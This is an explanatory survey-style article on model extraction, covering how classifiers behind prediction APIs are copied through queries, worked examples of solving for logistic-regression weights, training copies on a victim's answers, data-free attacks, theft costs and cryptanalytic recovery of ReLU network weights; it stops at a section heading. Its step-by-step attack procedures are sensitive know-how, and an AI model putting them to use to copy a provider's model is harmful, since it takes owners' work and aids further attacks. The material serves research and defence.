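# Model stealing: how machine-learning models are copied through queries, how they are defended, and what changes for quantum neural networks

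## What model stealing is and how its success is measured

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model by querying it. The attacker, who cannot see inside the model, sends it inputs, records the outputs, and uses these pairs either to train a model that behaves like the original or to calculate the original's parameters. Model stealing became an active research subject in 2016, when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a smaller prediction service, for a few cents' worth of queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, collected 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers.

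The victim model is the model under attack, and the copy is the model the attacker builds. Papers also call the victim the "target" or "oracle", and the copy the "substitute", "surrogate" or "clone".

### Models, queries and answers

A trained model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. The model's architecture is its structure, meaning the number and types of layers and how they are connected.

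Companies that have paid for all this usually keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it through an API, an interface through which one program sends an input and gets a result back. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this business machine learning as a service, typically with a charge per query. A query is one input together with the answer it returns. The attacker has what the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls *query access*, the capability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations.

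How much a model's answer reveals depends on its form. For a classifier that sorts photos into cat, dog and fox, a hard label is only the most probable class, such as "cat". A soft label gives a probability for every class, say 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, here 4.0, 1.6 and 0.2. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits carry slightly more information than soft labels. Some interfaces return more than a hard label but less than a full soft label, such as the top label with its probability or the few most probable classes, while a language model returns text.

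Some services also return an explanation, such as the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. An explanation can help an attacker far more than a label, even though every parameter stays hidden. *SoK* (2026), a study of privacy attacks through explainable AI, therefore separates what the attacker knows about the model from what the interface returns, although the usual term "black box" covers both.

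Breaking into a server and taking the weight file is a different crime from copying a model through queries, and it has different remedies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* covers this kind of theft, and a page of the same name by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to commit it. Firewalls, protected hardware and computation on encrypted models help against it. However, the security researcher Asokan points out in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* that they are insufficient against a client who extracts the model through its API.

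Side channels are also outside the subject. These are physical or timing traces that a computer gives off as it runs a model, such as the power a chip draws, and researchers have recovered a network's weights from them. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) excludes side channels because careful redesign can close most of them, whereas extraction through queries should keep working as long as the model gives genuine answers.

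### Why anyone would steal a model

The most obvious motive for stealing a model is to avoid paying for its predictions. In 2016, Google let model owners charge other users for them, at a minimum of $0.50 per thousand queries, and a customer with a copy no longer has to pay. A copy also saves the cost of building a model, which Asokan breaks down into gathering data, labelling it, hiring people who know which training method to choose, and computing time. The thief may then offer a rival service. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that, partly for this reason, many providers' terms of service forbid distillation, the otherwise ordinary technique of training one model on another's outputs.

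Stealing a model may not be cheaper than building one honestly. Shafran and colleagues compared the costs for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photos in ten classes. Labelling all of them at $0.04 each costs $2,400, and collecting the photos is practically free. One well-known attack uses no real photos and needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photos breaks even at $0.80 a query. But that attacker is using the victim model as a labelling service, and another service may be cheaper. They conclude that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat. However, their calculation covers a small benchmark with cheap labels, so it is weak evidence about models that cost far more to train than their data costs to label.

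Other attackers want the copy so they can prepare attacks on the original model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call this motive reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. Someone who wants to get spam past a filter can test thousands of messages on a copy without the filter's owner noticing. An attacker can also use the copy, whose parameters are visible, to design adversarial examples (inputs altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies them) and then send them to the victim model.

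A copy can also expose the training data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face-recognition model trained on 40 people and an existing attack that reconstructs a recognisable face from a model's answers. The attack needs about 20,600 queries per face when run directly against the victim model, or about 800,000 for all 40. They instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces offline from the copy. This took roughly a twentieth of the queries.

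### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

These motives call for different kinds of copy, and Jagielski and colleagues sorted attacks by which kind they aim at. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the correct class. Matching the victim model's mistakes has no value to such a person. Reconnaissance calls for fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the victim model, right or wrong. In symbols, for N test inputs x with correct classes y:

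accuracy = (number of inputs where copy(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs where copy(x) = victim(x)) / N

Functional equivalence, the strictest goal, requires copy(x) = victim(x) for every possible input, including inputs no honest customer would send. Jagielski and colleagues' definition requires the whole output to match, including the probabilities.

An invented example with four photos and one image of random pixels shows how the measures come apart.

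| Input | Correct class | Victim model | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Photo 2 | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Photo 3 | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Photo 4 | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Random pixels | none | dog | cat | cat | dog |
| **Accuracy on photos** | | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| **Fidelity on photos** | | | 75% | 100% | 100% |
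| **Functionally equivalent** | | | no | no | possibly |

Copy A classifies more accurately but matches the victim model less closely. Copy B repeats the victim's error on photo 4 and differs from the victim only on the random pixels. Copy C has passed every test so far, but those tests don't prove that it would match the victim on other inputs.

In practice, accuracy and fidelity are often close, because two models that both classify an input correctly also agree on it. One victim model in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments classified 95.75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A copy made with 250 queries and additional unlabelled training images reached 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity.

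Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small neural network with 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with it on 98.17% of ordinary test data and on 94.32% of inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. Reconnaissance may depend on how well the copy matches the victim model on unusual inputs. Some papers therefore also report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the copy that also fool the victim model. Oliynyk and colleagues found no agreed way of measuring transferability. In the twelve papers they compared, the largest permitted alteration to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations fool almost any model more easily.

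An even stricter goal, recovering the exact parameters the owner trained, is impossible through queries alone for common networks. Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and a constant, pass on the total if it is positive, and output zero if it is negative. Doubling the constant and all the weights going into such a unit, then halving the weights coming out, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. An attacker therefore cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them, and can at most find one of the networks that behave identically.

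Jagielski and colleagues proved that confirming even functional equivalence is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, including for someone who has both models' weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses a relaxed version, in which the copy's output must stay within a small error of the victim model's on all but a billionth of inputs. NIST (2025) uses "functionally equivalent" more loosely, for a reconstructed model that achieves similar performance at the task, which is closer to what Jagielski and colleagues mean by accuracy.

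### What the attacker knows beforehand

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk et al., 2022), a survey of the field, calls a model a black box when the attacker can get only its outputs, a white box when the attacker knows its architecture and parameters, and a grey box for anything in between. It further classifies black-box attackers by whether their copy uses the victim model's architecture, by the form of the answers they receive, and by the data they have for queries. This data may come from the same source as the victim model's training set, from the same field (other photos of traffic signs, for example), or from an unrelated one. Attackers with no real data must generate inputs artificially.

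This makes 24 combinations. A quarter of them had no published attack, and none had more than eleven papers. Query budgets, the number of queries an attacker can afford or risk making, ranged from under 10,000 to over a million. So 90% fidelity may have been considerably harder to reach in one paper than in another.

Of these advantages, having the right data seems to matter most. Shafran and colleagues found that access to inputs like those the victim model was trained on mattered more than any clever choice of queries. They estimate a 0.00001% chance that a randomly generated input falls in the region that matters for a CIFAR-10 model. Researchers disagree about how often real attackers have such data. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that attackers can rarely find a similar dataset on the internet, so it uses no real data and only hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues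 think that data from the same field may be the most realistic case, at least for images, and note that it is the least studied.

### The simplest theft, worked through

For one common type of model the attacker needs no data and hardly any queries. Logistic regression decides between two classes. It multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

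p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w·x stands for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and so on. Anyone who knows p can undo the squeezing:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can compute the left side from the model's answer, and the right side is linear in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the unknowns, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

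Suppose the victim model takes two inputs and returns probabilities to three decimals. Three queries give three equations.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1.00 | b = 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3.01 | w₁ + b = 3.01 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.00 | w₂ + b = 0.00 |

So b = 1, w₂ = −1 and w₁ = 2.01. The true w₁ is 2, and the small error comes from rounding the second answer. This error barely changes the output. For the new input (1, 1), the copy returns 0.882 and the victim model returns 0.881.

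Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the victim models on every input tested. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so a model trained on ten million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred. They also copied a model on Amazon's live service that recognises handwritten digits from 64 input features. With ten classes, it has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, and the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, but they used the same interface as any customer.

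Decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no or multiple-choice splits, have no such formula to invert. The researchers instead used the confidence value to identify which branch an input had followed, and changed one input feature at a time to find where that value changed. They recovered the full structure of a credit-scoring tree with 26 end points on BigML using 1,150 queries.

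An obvious defence is to return less information with each query. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals made no difference to the equation-solving attack on models with several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still far outperformed attacks that use hard labels, meaning the predicted class without a score. With hard labels alone, the attacker has no equations to solve, because a label shows only which side of the dividing line an input falls on. The attacker then has to search back and forth for points where the label changes, a method that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published in 2005. For the two-class models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as equation solving needed, but still cost only about a dollar at $0.50 per thousand queries.

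A more complicated victim model does slow the attack down. With one hidden layer between input and output, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to search for an approximate solution by computer. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a network with 2,225 parameters, and with 11,125 queries their copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test data. Zhao and colleagues report that for deep networks, which have many such layers, the equations become increasingly hard even to write down.

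## Training a copy on the victim's answers

An attacker who cannot solve a deep network's equations can train a copy instead. The owner trained the original on examples that people had labelled, and the attacker uses the victim model's answers as the labels. The procedure is a loop:

1. Choose a batch of inputs, such as photos from the internet or images that a program generates.
2. Send them to the victim model and record the answers.
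3. Store each input with its answer.
4. Train the copy on the stored pairs, adjusting its weights to shrink the gap between its answers and the victim's.
5. Use the results so far to choose a more useful batch, and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) calls the stored pairs the transfer set. Simple attacks skip step 5 and choose every input at the start. The copy can have a different architecture from the victim model. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker can take any standard image network and replace its last layer with one that has an output for each of the victim's classes. This network is usually pretrained, meaning that someone has already trained it on a large general collection such as ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes.

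Most research has gone into choosing the inputs. Xiao, Hu and colleagues listed eleven well-known attacks in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025) and found attempts to improve the training in step 4 in only two of them.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the loss

Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures the gap between two answers. Let p₁, p₂, … be the victim's probabilities for the K classes and q₁, q₂, … the copy's. If the victim model returns only a hard label c, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

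L_hard = −log q_c

which is zero when the copy gives class c a probability of 1. For a soft label, the loss weights every class by the victim's probability:

L_soft = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + p_K log q_K)

Many papers instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p_k log(p_k / q_k) over all classes. It equals L_soft minus a quantity that depends only on the victim's answer, so training on either gives the same copy.

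Take the photo from the previous section that the victim model labels 0.90 cat, 0.08 dog and 0.02 fox, and suppose that an unfinished copy gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The hard-label loss is 0.36, the soft-label loss 0.50 and the KL divergence 0.12. A training step moves each of the copy's logits in proportion to the target minus the copy's answer:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's answer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
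| Copy's answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Push from the soft label | +0.20 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

Training on a soft label stops changing the copy's probabilities once they match the victim's. Training on the hard label "cat" keeps raising the copy's probability for "cat" towards 1, and the label doesn't show that the victim gave "dog" a higher probability than "fox" for the same image.

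Information theory limits how much more a soft label can reveal than a hard one. A hard label among K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes and 8 bits for 256, and less if some classes are more common than others. A soft label for ten classes, given in whole percentages, can take about 4.3 trillion values, so it can carry up to 42 bits. The actual figure is much lower because most of those values rarely occur.

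How much accuracy a copy loses by training on hard labels instead of soft ones depends on the inputs. On a victim model with 256 classes of objects, Orekondy and colleagues found that copies trained on hard labels had 76% to 84% of the accuracy that full soft labels gave. Copies trained on the two highest probabilities reached 91%, and those trained on the five highest reached 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimals lowered accuracy by only 1%. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found a bigger drop on the same dataset, from 68.5% accuracy to 41.9%. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% for a model that distinguishes 200 bird species, but hardly changed for one with 43 traffic signs. The researchers attributed the differences to the number of classes, but their CIFAR-10 result fits this explanation badly, since accuracy fell from 71.1% to 53.6% with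 only ten classes.

Both teams queried with photos unrelated to the victim's task. Shafran and colleagues instead used photos from the victim's own training set, and copies trained on soft labels, hard labels and the true human labels learned at about the same speed and were almost equally accurate. Soft labels hardly helped, probably because a clear photo of a cat gets "cat" with near certainty, so the other probabilities add little, whereas a photo that belongs to no class gets a spread of probabilities that carries much more information. If this is right, hiding the probabilities would mainly hinder attackers who lack suitable data.

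### Choosing the inputs

The first copies of deep networks were meant for reconnaissance. In 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues started with a few inputs of the right kind, trained a rough copy on the victim's labels, and used the copy to make new inputs. They moved each stored input x a small step λ in the direction in which the copy's score for its label changes fastest:

new x = x + λ · sign(gradient of the copy's score at x)

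They then queried the victim model with the new inputs and retrained. Over several rounds, the inputs reveal more of the decision boundary, the line where the answer switches from one class to another. This helps in designing adversarial examples, but the copy does not make a good product. According to *D-ADD* (2025), such copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks. Correia-Silva and colleagues report just over 80% accuracy for one on handwritten digits, an easy task, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the method's success as limited to small datasets. CloudLeak, which Honggang Yu and colleagues published in 2020, applied the idea to commercial image services. It queried them with adversarial examples made on a local model and fine-tuned a pretrained network on the answers.

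Ordinary photos worked better for stealing a model's function, even when they were unrelated to the model's task. Correia-Silva and colleagues sent about 3.4 million general photos to models that recognise facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings in satellite images, and kept only the hard labels. Their copies reached at least 93.7% of the victims' performance, and at least 98.6% after further training on photos from each victim's field. A copy of Microsoft's emotion-recognition service reached 97.3% of the original's performance.

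Orekondy and colleagues got by with 60,000 queries per victim, using random ImageNet photos, soft labels and a pretrained copy.

| Victim's task | Share of its classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

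More than 90% of the species that the copy of the bird model later identified were missing from its training photos. The researchers also spent $30 on queries to a commercial service that describes faces, and their copy had 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy on their test sets. They used photos of faces for this attack because the service returned nothing for photos without a face.

Unrelated images, such as photos of lorries, can help an attacker copy a bird classifier. Shafran and colleagues explain this with a model that separates two classes by a straight line. Two queries anywhere along the line reveal all of it, including the part that matters for the task. If the line bends outside the relevant region, queries from outside that region mislead the attacker, who then needs at least six queries, or ten if the line bends more. They then built bends of this kind into real victim models,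 which gave false but consistent answers to inputs they classified with low confidence. Copies that relied on unrelated queries lost most of their advantage. Unrelated photos therefore seem to work because ordinary networks apply the same features to every image, not because any large set of queries would work.

#### Letting earlier answers guide the next query

Orekondy and colleagues also tested step 5 of the loop. Their program sorted the pool of photos by category and drew more often from categories that had earned high rewards. The reward was higher if the victim was confident, if its answers covered many classes, and if the copy still disagreed with it. When the pool included the victim's own training photos, the copy reached 68.3% accuracy on birds with 10,000 queries, where random choice had needed 60,000. With only unrelated ImageNet photos in the pool, the gain over random choice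 shrank to 1.7 percentage points on birds, and on eye disease the copy got worse.

The ActiveThief preprint, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), treats the choice of queries as active learning, which covers methods for choosing which unlabelled examples to have labelled. These methods often pick the examples that the model being trained is least sure of. Orekondy and colleagues found that rewarding uncertain answers from the victim model worked less well than rewarding confident ones, because the photos that drew uncertain answers were mostly irrelevant to the victim's task.

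#### Making inputs without any data

Attackers with no photos can train a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into images. In data-free model extraction, which Truong and colleagues published in 2021, the generator is trained to increase the disagreement between the copy and the victim, while the copy is trained to reduce it. The generator therefore keeps producing images that the copy still gets wrong. MAZE, which Kariyappa and colleagues published the same year, uses a similar method.

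Training the generator requires the slope of the victim's answer with respect to the image, which the attacker cannot compute without the weights. The attacker estimates it by changing the image slightly in a random direction u and querying again:

slope along u ≈ (answer at x + εu − answer at x) / ε

Each estimate covers one direction among the thousands of numbers that make up an image, so these attacks need millions of queries, while *Knockoff Nets* needs thousands. Orekondy and colleagues put the usual price of image recognition at $1 to $2 per thousand queries. At that price, 60,000 queries cost $60 to $120, and the 20 million queries of a standard data-free attack cost $20,000 to $40,000.

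### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly made these methods more efficient or more exact. MetaDFME, the data-free attack in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries and improved slowly from there. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the original data-free attack had less than half of MetaDFME's accuracy even with three times as many queries. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker produces images with a diffusion model, the technology behind many AI image generators, instead of training a generator against the victim. The attacker pretrains the copy on these images, then queries the victim once for each image in a selected subset, using only hard labels.

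Xiao and colleagues left the choice of inputs alone and worked on the training. Their add-on, MEBooster, can be combined with any attack that follows the loop. It first estimates some of the victim's weights, so that the copy starts closer to the victim than a random network would. Suppose the attacker sends random inputs x, each number in them drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², and multiplies every answer F(x) by its input. By a result called Stein's lemma, the average of these products gives the average slope of the victim's function:

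average of F(x)·x / σ² = average slope of F = A · W₁

Here W₁ holds the weights of the first layer and A is an unknown table that mixes them. Sparse dictionary learning separates the two by assuming that many entries of W₁ are close to zero. MEBooster then makes each layer of the copy five times as wide as the victim's, so more units have a chance of ending up near a victim unit. After the usual loop, it trains the copy once more on all the stored pairs, including early ones the loop had stopped using.

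These are the fidelities before and after, in per cent, on two sets of small images and one of news articles:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | AG's News (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free extraction | 91.35 → 98.99 | 58.63 → 94.32 | 83.04 → 98.52 |
| MAZE | 68.82 → 82.54 | 71.47 → 96.50 | 34.83 → 92.93 |
| ActiveThief | 83.54 → 87.86 | 78.07 → 86.28 | 68.82 → 76.12 |

MEBooster's largest gain, 58.10 percentage points, was for MAZE on news articles, where the original attack had largely failed, although the paper's summary describes it as a gain "in image classification". The largest gain on images was 35.69 points, for data-free extraction on Fashion-MNIST, and widening the copy alone produced 34 of those points. The estimated weights were only 1% to 16% closer to the real ones than random values were. ActiveThief, the only one of the three attacks that uses real data,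 gained at most 8.2 points on any dataset, and MEBooster had some extra queries for its first stage in those tests.

The improvement is still large when the copy is used to prepare attacks on the victim. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial examples made on the data-free copy transferred to the victim 18.64% of the time without the improvement and 96.99% with it. Computing time also rose, from about 3 hours to 43 for the data-free attack on CIFAR-10. That attack also used 50 million queries, with soft labels. Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows roughly what type of network the victim is, although the gains mostly remained when they gave the copy a different architecture.

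Papers from 2026 still build on the older attacks. *T2S* (2026) treats it as established that a copy can perform about as well as the victim model, given enough queries. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses *Knockoff Nets* as one of its two standard attacks. It reserves a fifth of each dataset for the attacker, whose data therefore comes from the same source as the victim's.

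### Does it work without a pretrained copy and suitable data?

Atli and colleagues repeated the *Knockoff Nets* attack with 100,000 ImageNet photos and largely confirmed its results, but pointed out that the attack assumes a pretrained network for the copy, an unlimited supply of varied photos, and soft labels. The copies were much less accurate when the victim had been trained from scratch instead of fine-tuned from a pretrained network. For traffic signs, the copy of a fine-tuned victim reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with the victim's 98.1%, while the copy of a small victim trained from scratch reached 54.5%, compared with the victim's 91.5%. On CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 61.4%, although the victim trained from scratch was also 10 points less accurate. When they queried other models with only eye scans, the copies' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%.

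The experiment with small victims changed the victim model but kept the copy pretrained. It therefore shows that a copy does better when it and the victim both started from similar pretrained networks, but not how well an attacker without a pretrained network would do.

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, provide stronger evidence that starting from a pretrained network matters. Their copies were vision transformers, large image networks pretrained on 14 million photos, and were trained using only 5,000 random ImageNet photos and the victim's hard labels. When the victim was a CIFAR-10 model built on the same kind of transformer, the copy agreed with it on 94.28% of test images, compared with 73.20% when the victim was built on ResNet-18, a smaller and older network. They conclude that models built on large pretrained networks are easier to steal. In this experiment,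 however, owner and thief both kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the last one. If both start with the same public network, the thief only has to copy the last layer. The ResNet-18 victim was also wrong about a fifth of the time, and the copy was slightly more accurate, which lowers agreement without making the copy less useful.

With large pretrained networks and the same 5,000 queries, agreement was still only 60.52% for indoor scenes and 62.94% for 256 kinds of object, even against the transformer victim. In the second case, 5,000 photos amount to fewer than 20 per class, and most of them show something outside those classes.

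CIFAR-10 is the one task on which several teams tried different inputs. Their victim models differ, so small gaps in this table mean little.

| Study | Inputs | Queries | Labels | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and Varma | ImageNet photos, large pretrained copy | 5,000 | hard | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Atli and colleagues | ImageNet photos, pretrained copy | 100,000 | soft | 94.6% | 88.2% |
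| Shafran and colleagues | A tenth of the victim's training photos | 5,000 | soft | 95.5% | 79.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues, ActiveThief | Shrunken ImageNet photos | 50,000 | soft | 90.1% | 82.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues, data-free extraction | Generated images | 50 million | soft | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues, MAZE | Generated images | 50 million | soft | 90.1% | 67.5% |

The data-free result contradicts the objection in its strict form. That copy started from random weights and its attacker had no photos, yet it came within three points of the victim model. It needed 500 times as many queries as Atli and colleagues' copy. A pretrained network and suitable data can therefore substitute for queries, and to some extent for each other. Shafran and colleagues found that an attacker with 1% of the training photos could raise accuracy by up to 50% by adding other inputs, while one with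 half of them gained at most 1.4%.

Atli and colleagues concluded that realistic attackers can copy complex models effectively. They expected such attackers to know what the victim model is for and to collect unlabelled photos of that kind from search engines or data vendors. Their doubt about attacks on services that return only the top ten or twenty classes looks too strong, since Orekondy and colleagues copied models nearly as well from the five highest probabilities as from the full set. The objection is strongest for a specialised model whose inputs are hard to find, on a service that returns only hard labels and charges enough to rule out millions of queries.

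### When theft is cheaper than training

Shafran and colleagues reduce the question to an inequality. Theft pays if

(number of queries) × (price per query + cost of one input) < (number of training examples) × (price per label + cost of one example)

with the cost of training on top for both sides. The eye-disease model is a favourable case for a thief. Its owner needed about 34,000 labelled scans. Even at the $0.04 per label that Shafran and colleagues quote for everyday photos, labelling them would cost about $1,360, and doctors charge far more. The 60,000 queries would cost at most $120 at the prices above, and ImageNet photos are free. But the thief gets a worse model, with 47.7% accuracy where the original has 58.1%.

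Pretrained networks make theft cheaper, but they help honest developers too. Raj and Varma's 5,000 queries would cost $5 to $10. An honest developer who starts from the same pretrained network may also need only a few thousand labels to build an everyday photo classifier. Buying 5,000 labels costs $200, so theft would save only about $190.

If a suitable labelled dataset is already public, an attacker saves nothing on labels by using the victim's answers. Copies trained on those answers were also no more accurate than copies trained on the true labels. CIFAR-10 is free to download with its labels, so the attacks that researchers have studied most closely would save a real thief nothing. Theft makes more financial sense where labels require experts, or where the owner's data has no public equivalent but the attacker can still find inputs that are close enough. A stolen copy also remains useful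 for reconnaissance, because a model trained on public labels does not reproduce the victim's particular mistakes.

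## Recovering a network's exact weights from queries

A copy trained on the victim's answers imitates the victim, but its weights are different. Since 2020, cryptographers have worked towards the stricter goal of calculating the victim's own weights from its answers. For logistic regression, solving a few dozen linear equations is enough. Deep networks are not linear overall, but one very common type is linear within small regions of the input space, and an attacker can work out its weights from the borders between these regions.

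Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov began this line of work in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They compare a network to a block cipher, which encrypts data by scrambling it in repeated rounds, and the network's weights to the cipher's secret key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers whose keys stay secret from an attacker who can choose the inputs. Engineers design networks to be accurate, not to resist such an attacker, so the researchers thought it would be deeply surprising if networks did resist one.

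Even "exact" recovery has a limit, because queries cannot reveal the scale of each unit's weights or the order of units within a layer.

### Where the folds come from

Each unit in these networks adds its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, to get a total t. It then outputs max(0, t), a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The unit is on if t is positive and off otherwise.

As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. A graph of the output therefore consists of flat pieces joined along folds, and each fold lies where one unit's total is exactly zero. Take a network with a single ReLU unit:

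f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 1

Where the unit is off, f is always 1 and its slope is (0, 0). Where the unit is on, f equals 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, with slope (6, −2).

An attacker who sees only the answers starts by looking for the fold. Along the line x₂ = 0, queries near x₁ = 0 all return 1, while queries at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1.1 return 5 and 5.6, a slope of 6. The slope has changed, so there is a fold in between. Extending both straight stretches until they meet puts it at x₁ = 1/3. Six queries then give the slopes on either side:

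| | Starting point | Step of 0.1 in x₁ | Step of 0.1 in x₂ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the fold | f(0.2, 0) = 1 | f(0.3, 0) = 1 | f(0.2, 0.1) = 1 | (0, 0) |
| Right of the fold | f(0.5, 0) = 2 | f(0.6, 0) = 2.6 | f(0.5, 0.1) = 1.8 | (6, −2) |

The slope jumps by (6, −2), which is the outgoing weight 2 times the incoming weights (3, −1). The attacker cannot separate the two factors but knows the direction of the incoming weights, and can therefore write them as (1, −1/3). The unit's total is zero at the fold point (1/3, 0), so the bias must be −1/3. Two of the earlier answers, f(0, 0) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 5, then give an output bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6. The copy is 6 · max(0, x₁ − x₂/3 − 1/3) + 1, which is the same function as f.

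In a larger network, many other units are active near the fold. They contribute the same slope on both sides, so subtracting one side's slope from the other's cancels their contributions and leaves only that of the unit that switched.

### Signs and deeper layers

Papers call the direction, known only up to a factor, the unit's signature. The size of the factor doesn't matter, but its sign does, because it determines on which side of the fold the unit is active. The slope jump doesn't reveal the sign, because max(0, t) and max(0, −t) fold in the same place with the same jump. They differ by t, a linear term that other units could be supplying. In the example, the sign is clear because one side is flat, but in a network with many active units, neither side is.

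If the first layer has no more units than the network has inputs, the attacker can usually find one input that raises a single unit's total and another that lowers it, without changing the other units in that layer. The output stays the same only for the change on the side where the unit is off. In deeper layers the attacker often can't isolate a unit this way, so the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs. A layer of 16 units has 65,536 combinations, and a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶, far more than any computer could test.

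The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Query along random lines and search for folds.
2. At each fold point, measure the slope jump and calculate a signature.
3. Group the fold points that belong to the same unit, and discard those from deeper layers.
4. Settle each unit's sign and calculate its bias.
5. "Peel off" the layer by calculating its outputs for any input, treat these as the inputs of the remaining network, and start again. The last layer has no ReLU and follows from linear equations.

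From the second layer on, step 2 usually gives only part of a signature. About half the units in the previous layer are off at any given input, and a fold point at that input gives no information about the weights attached to them. Suppose a unit has five incoming weights, and two fold points give the partial signatures (2, −4, ?, 6, ?) and (1, −2, ?, ?, 5). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, which suggests that both points belong to the same unit. Halving the first signature and merging it with the second gives (1, −2, ?, 3, 5). To find the missing entry, the attacker follows the fold to inputs where the third unit in the previous layer is on.

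Small errors also build up from layer to layer. Slopes are measured by comparing answers to nearly identical inputs, which leaves an error of about one in a million in the first layer's weights. The error grows to about one in ten thousand by the second layer, which can be enough to stop the attack at the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore refine each layer before moving on, by collecting more fold points for every unit and recalculating its weights so that its total is zero at all of them.

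Their results show how the cost depends on a network's shape:

| Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in the copy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 0.00000004 |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | less than a trillionth |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 0.00000009 |

The largest network, trained to read handwritten digits, took less than an hour to copy. At $1 to $2 per thousand queries, copying it would cost $3,000 to $6,000. But it has only one hidden layer, and the deepest network in the table is also the smallest.

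### From three layers to eight

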